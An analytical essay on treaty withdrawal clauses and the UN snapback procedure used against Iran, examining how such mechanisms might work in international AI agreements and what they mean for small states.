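Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. States had withdrawn from only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, so a few treaties probably account for a large share of the withdrawals.

Withdrawals from international organisations show a similar pattern. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* describes a dataset of 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and finds that they have not become more common in the past 10 to 15 years.

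These counts miss some of the ways states use withdrawal clauses. Helfer left out notices that governments revoked before they took effect, and threats to leave go uncounted because a state can make them without filing a notice. United Nations University (2026) finds that governments often threaten to leave organisations but have not carried out most of these threats. The counts also give every exit equal weight, although the same research finds that an organisation is more likely to collapse after a founding member leaves.

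### The same clause in strong and weak hands

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member the same right to leave. A member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and explain which extraordinary events justify its decision.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice just before it took effect, and announced its withdrawal again in 2003. Many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, but its leaving the treaty did not make the United States give up any warheads. Other states took its threat to leave seriously because it had a reactor and could make plutonium. A small state with no nuclear programme would have alarmed almost nobody by leaving.

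When a strong state leaves a treaty, the treaty may lose its purpose. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which it and the Soviet Union had limited their defences against each other's missiles. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but could not keep the treaty in force alone. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 explicitly allowed one member to end its limits on warships for all members by giving two years' notice, which Japan did in 1934.

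Strong states can also use exit to improve their bargaining position. Helfer describes how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s and withdrew its funding, then rejoined after both had changed. In the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the old global trade agreement as they joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the whole WTO package or lose their trading rights under the old agreement. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival body and rejoined ten years later. It gained some freedom, but it had no comparable way to make larger countries change their policies.

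The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Under Article 35 (Council of Europe, 2024), a member can leave the treaty at any time without giving a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so notice received on 10 January takes effect on 1 May.

Nobody needs this clause yet, because the convention is not in force. It requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it had 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified it. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. The United States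 signed in 2024 and can avoid the main obligations by never ratifying.

If the convention enters into force and San Marino later leaves, its public authorities would no longer have to follow the convention, but San Marino would have no more control over a chatbot from California than before. If the United States joined and then left, the convention would lose the country where most leading developers are based. Even then, the effect might be modest, because the convention excludes national defence, does not require members to apply it to national security work, and lets them choose how to address risks from private companies.

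### How snapback reverses the burden

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the EU. In return, Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions. The Western governments worried that Iran might break the deal and that Russia would then veto new sanctions, so the resolution included a way to restore the old ones.

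Security Council Report (2025), a group that monitors the Council, describes two stages:

1. A participant that believes another is seriously breaking the deal takes the complaint to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
2. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which starts a 30-day clock. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.

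The old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days unless the Council has adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. The resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from any of the five permanent members.

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits, and inspectors had lost most of their access after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington.

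South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required draft on 8 September. It did not schedule an immediate vote because negotiations were continuing, as Security Council Report explains. Two days later, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency announced an agreement with Iran on how to resume cooperation, but the agreement did not satisfy the Europeans.

On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in the Council to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the record of the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

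The same preferences would have produced the opposite result under the Council's usual procedure. The left-hand column of this table assumes that each member would have voted on a proposal for new sanctions in line with those preferences.

| | Proposal to impose new sanctions | Proposal to keep sanctions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 9 | 4 |
| Against | 4, including Russia and China | 9, including Britain, France and the United States |
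| Abstaining | 2 | 2 |
| Result | Russia and China veto it, and Iran stays free of UN sanctions | It fails, and the sanctions return |

Russia and China could not win the nine Security Council votes they needed to pass their draft, whereas the French government could win the votes to renew its expiring surveillance law. Even with nine votes in favor, Britain or France could have vetoed the draft. Germany had no seat on the Council that year, but it could still start the countdown to the sanctions' return because it was a participant in the deal.

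### Who disputed the sanctions?

At the September meeting, Russia raised a point of order and rejected the European governments' claim that they had triggered snapback, according to UN News (2025). Russia, China and Iran argued that the three governments had not properly completed the complaints stage and had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver the economic benefits it promised. The second argument has some merit, since European companies largely abandoned Iran after the United States left the deal in 2018 and threatened them with its own sanctions. But Resolution 2231 does not clearly say that a participant loses the right to trigger snapback by failing to keep its own commitments, and only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted.

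The United States had tried snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement and so kept its right to snapback under Resolution 2231, which named it as a participant. Almost every other Council member rejected this, and the Council's president refused to act. The resolution's text gave the United States a reasonable argument, but few governments wanted to let a country abandon a deal and then use its enforcement mechanism. The three European governments succeeded in 2025 partly because they had stayed in the deal.

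France, Germany and the United Kingdom also acted close to the deadline. Snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025 and the procedure took 30 days, so they had to notify the Security Council by mid-September. Russia would hold the Council's presidency in October and might have obstructed the procedure if they had waited.

The three governments had the means to bring back the UN sanctions. The EU restored its own measures within days, but Russia and China refused to recognise the UN sanctions. Their effect on Iran's economy is hard to separate from that of American sanctions, which had been in force since 2018. No new nuclear agreement followed, and by March 2026 the United States was fighting in Iran.

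The restored sanctions are likely to stay in force, at least formally, because lifting them would take a new Security Council resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

### Could an AI agreement use snapback?

An AI agreement could use snapback wherever one side suspends a restriction in return for a promise. Suppose 20 countries stop limiting chip sales to another country in return for being allowed to inspect its data centres. If any of the 20 reports a banned training run, the limits return after 30 days unless 14 of them vote to keep sales open. A small state could start this process alone, but the limits would return only if at least six others also withheld their votes.

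Snapback can restore the rules of an AI agreement, but it can't bring back chips already delivered or a model whose weights the country has published. The two stages of the procedure in Resolution 2231 could take 65 days, long enough for a developer to finish a training run and copy the model. An AI agreement would therefore need a shorter procedure, or a rule that stops disputed training as soon as a member complains.

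The larger problem is getting strong states to accept a system that restores sanctions without a veto. The permanent members of the Security Council gave up their veto over restoring sanctions in 2015 because Iran was the only target and the arrangement would end after ten years. An agreement on advanced AI would have to restrain the United States and China above all, and each would have to let other states restore penalties against it without being able to veto them.

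Washington and Beijing might find a milder version easier to accept, in which a breach by one country releases the others from their own limits. Both would have a reason to comply, since each fears the other's progress. A small state would gain nothing directly, because it has no large training runs to resume.

### Leaving an AI agreement without regaining the freedom to build

Barnett based his plan for restraining AI on a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would have no end date. Its withdrawal clause uses the "extraordinary events" wording of nuclear treaties and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help the other members certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves.

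The departing state would therefore leave the treaty's meetings and perhaps avoid its inspections, but it would still be unable to build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues want to reduce the need for "protective actions" against a state that leaves. If one country could withdraw and race towards superintelligence, others might follow.

Helfer describes a trade-off in how easy a treaty is to leave. Easy exit encourages more states to join and accept deeper commitments, but it also tempts them to leave when compliance becomes inconvenient and gives the others less reason to invest in the agreement. Very strict exit terms can keep states from joining, or lead them to cheat instead of leaving openly. The draft treaty accepts these risks because its drafters think a single defection could be catastrophic. A government that doubts this would have little reason to agree to such strict terms.

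The clause would probably also bind small states more tightly than large ones. If a country with one data centre refused to disable its chips, the other members could cut off its supply of new ones. If the United States or China refused, the others would have to either accept the refusal or enter a much more dangerous confrontation.

Finke recommends four months' notice instead. He imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match its leading members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began could resume development by the time the outsider's data centre was ready. With 12 months' notice, the member might have to wait another eight months.

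Finke's shorter period protects a member from an outsider, while the 12-month period protects the remaining members from a member that leaves. A departing great power would already have its data centres and could start training as soon as the notice ran out, so four months would leave the others little time to respond.

| Agreement | Notice | Reason required | Does the leaver regain its freedom? |
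|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 3 to 4 months | None | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events | Yes |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | None | Yes |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events | No, it must show that it can't build dangerous AI |

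Finke would also limit the agreement to five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing the limits on AI. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A strong member could therefore also get out by rejecting every set of conditions and then opposing the extension. Finke suggests that if unanimity looked too unlikely, the agreement could let a chosen group of members decide, but a small state would probably not be in that group.

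### Can a strong state tie its own hands?

A country may also want reassurance about how a stronger one will use AI that no treaty limits. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They want to reduce the risk that a frightened rival attacks first.

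A country's promise is credible if others believe the country will still want to keep it or will have no choice. Patell and Guest discuss two broad ways to make promises credible. *Costly signals* use a sacrifice or penalty to reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives. For example, a president could make a promise publicly so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. *Foreclosure guarantees* make the feared action very difficult or impossible.

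Public promises face what Patell and Guest call the *power shift* problem. Suppose breaking a promise would cost the United States $100 billion in lost trust and trade. That would deter it from breaking the promise for a gain of $20 billion today, but not if powerful AI later raises the gain to $5 trillion. An aggressive government could therefore convince everyone that its promise was sincere, then break it once the gain exceeded the cost.

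Intentions can also change, which is called the *type shift* problem. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under President Trump, rejoined under President Biden, and left again after Trump returned to office. A rival that trusts one president's promise still has to worry that the next president might break it.

Patell and Guest argue that restraint could still work because rivals are uncertain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give one country overwhelming power, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that it would then use that power to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 6%. If new safeguards cut the 40% to 20%, the risk falls to 3%, which might be low enough to make starting a war look like the worse choice. The safeguards don't have to be perfect, and they may only have to last until the rival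 expects to catch up.

Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour, building hardware that prevents AI from having certain abilities, and changing who can authorise its use. The instructions seem the weakest option, because the government or developer that wrote them could presumably rewrite them. Hardware limits would be more convincing if foreign inspectors could check them, but the United States might have to reveal military secrets to allow that.

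Small states would benefit from this kind of restraint mostly by accident. Washington has a reason to reassure a nuclear-armed rival that might attack, but a small country poses no such threat. It is also more likely to worry about losing access to a model than about being invaded. Washington could address that worry by letting an ally keep a working copy of a model on its own servers, as the Pentagon did with Claude. This would be close to a foreclosure guarantee. With Fable and Mythos, however, Washington has kept the power to cut off access again.

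### The trade deal between Malaysia and the United States

Small states more often sign agreements that restrain themselves. On 26 October 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. Washington kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%, below the 24% it had announced in April, and exempted some products. In return, Malaysia made several promises about digital policy:

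- It would not tax American companies' digital services.
- It would not discriminate against American digital services.
- It would not make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business.
- It would consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country that threatened essential American interests.

None of these promises clearly prevents Malaysia from blocking a harmful chatbot. Malaysia blocked Grok 11 weeks after the signing, under an obscenity law that applies to companies from any country. But the rule against discrimination gives an American company grounds to complain if the regulator acts against it but not against a Chinese competitor. The ban on demanding source code could also make it harder for Malaysia to require the kind of access to models that the European Commission has.

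The threat behind the agreement probably matters more than its wording. Suppose a small state sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, and the American tariff rises by five percentage points. If the state's exporters absorb half of the increase, they lose $500 million a year. If the government expects Washington to retaliate this way, blocking an American AI service is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $500 million of harm a year. The state could leave the agreement and recover its freedom to regulate, but leaving might bring the tariff back.

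The agreement could take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. Before that happened, the US Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the emergency powers law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise any tariffs. The ruling removed the legal basis for the 19% rate that Malaysia had made its promises to secure. In March, Malaysia's trade minister reportedly called the agreement void. It does not appear to have entered into force since, and it is unclear how far either government still feels bound by it.

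Washington can impose tariffs under other laws, so Malaysia still has reason to be careful. American importers, not Malaysia, won this reprieve by suing their own government. They included a family-owned company that sells educational toys.
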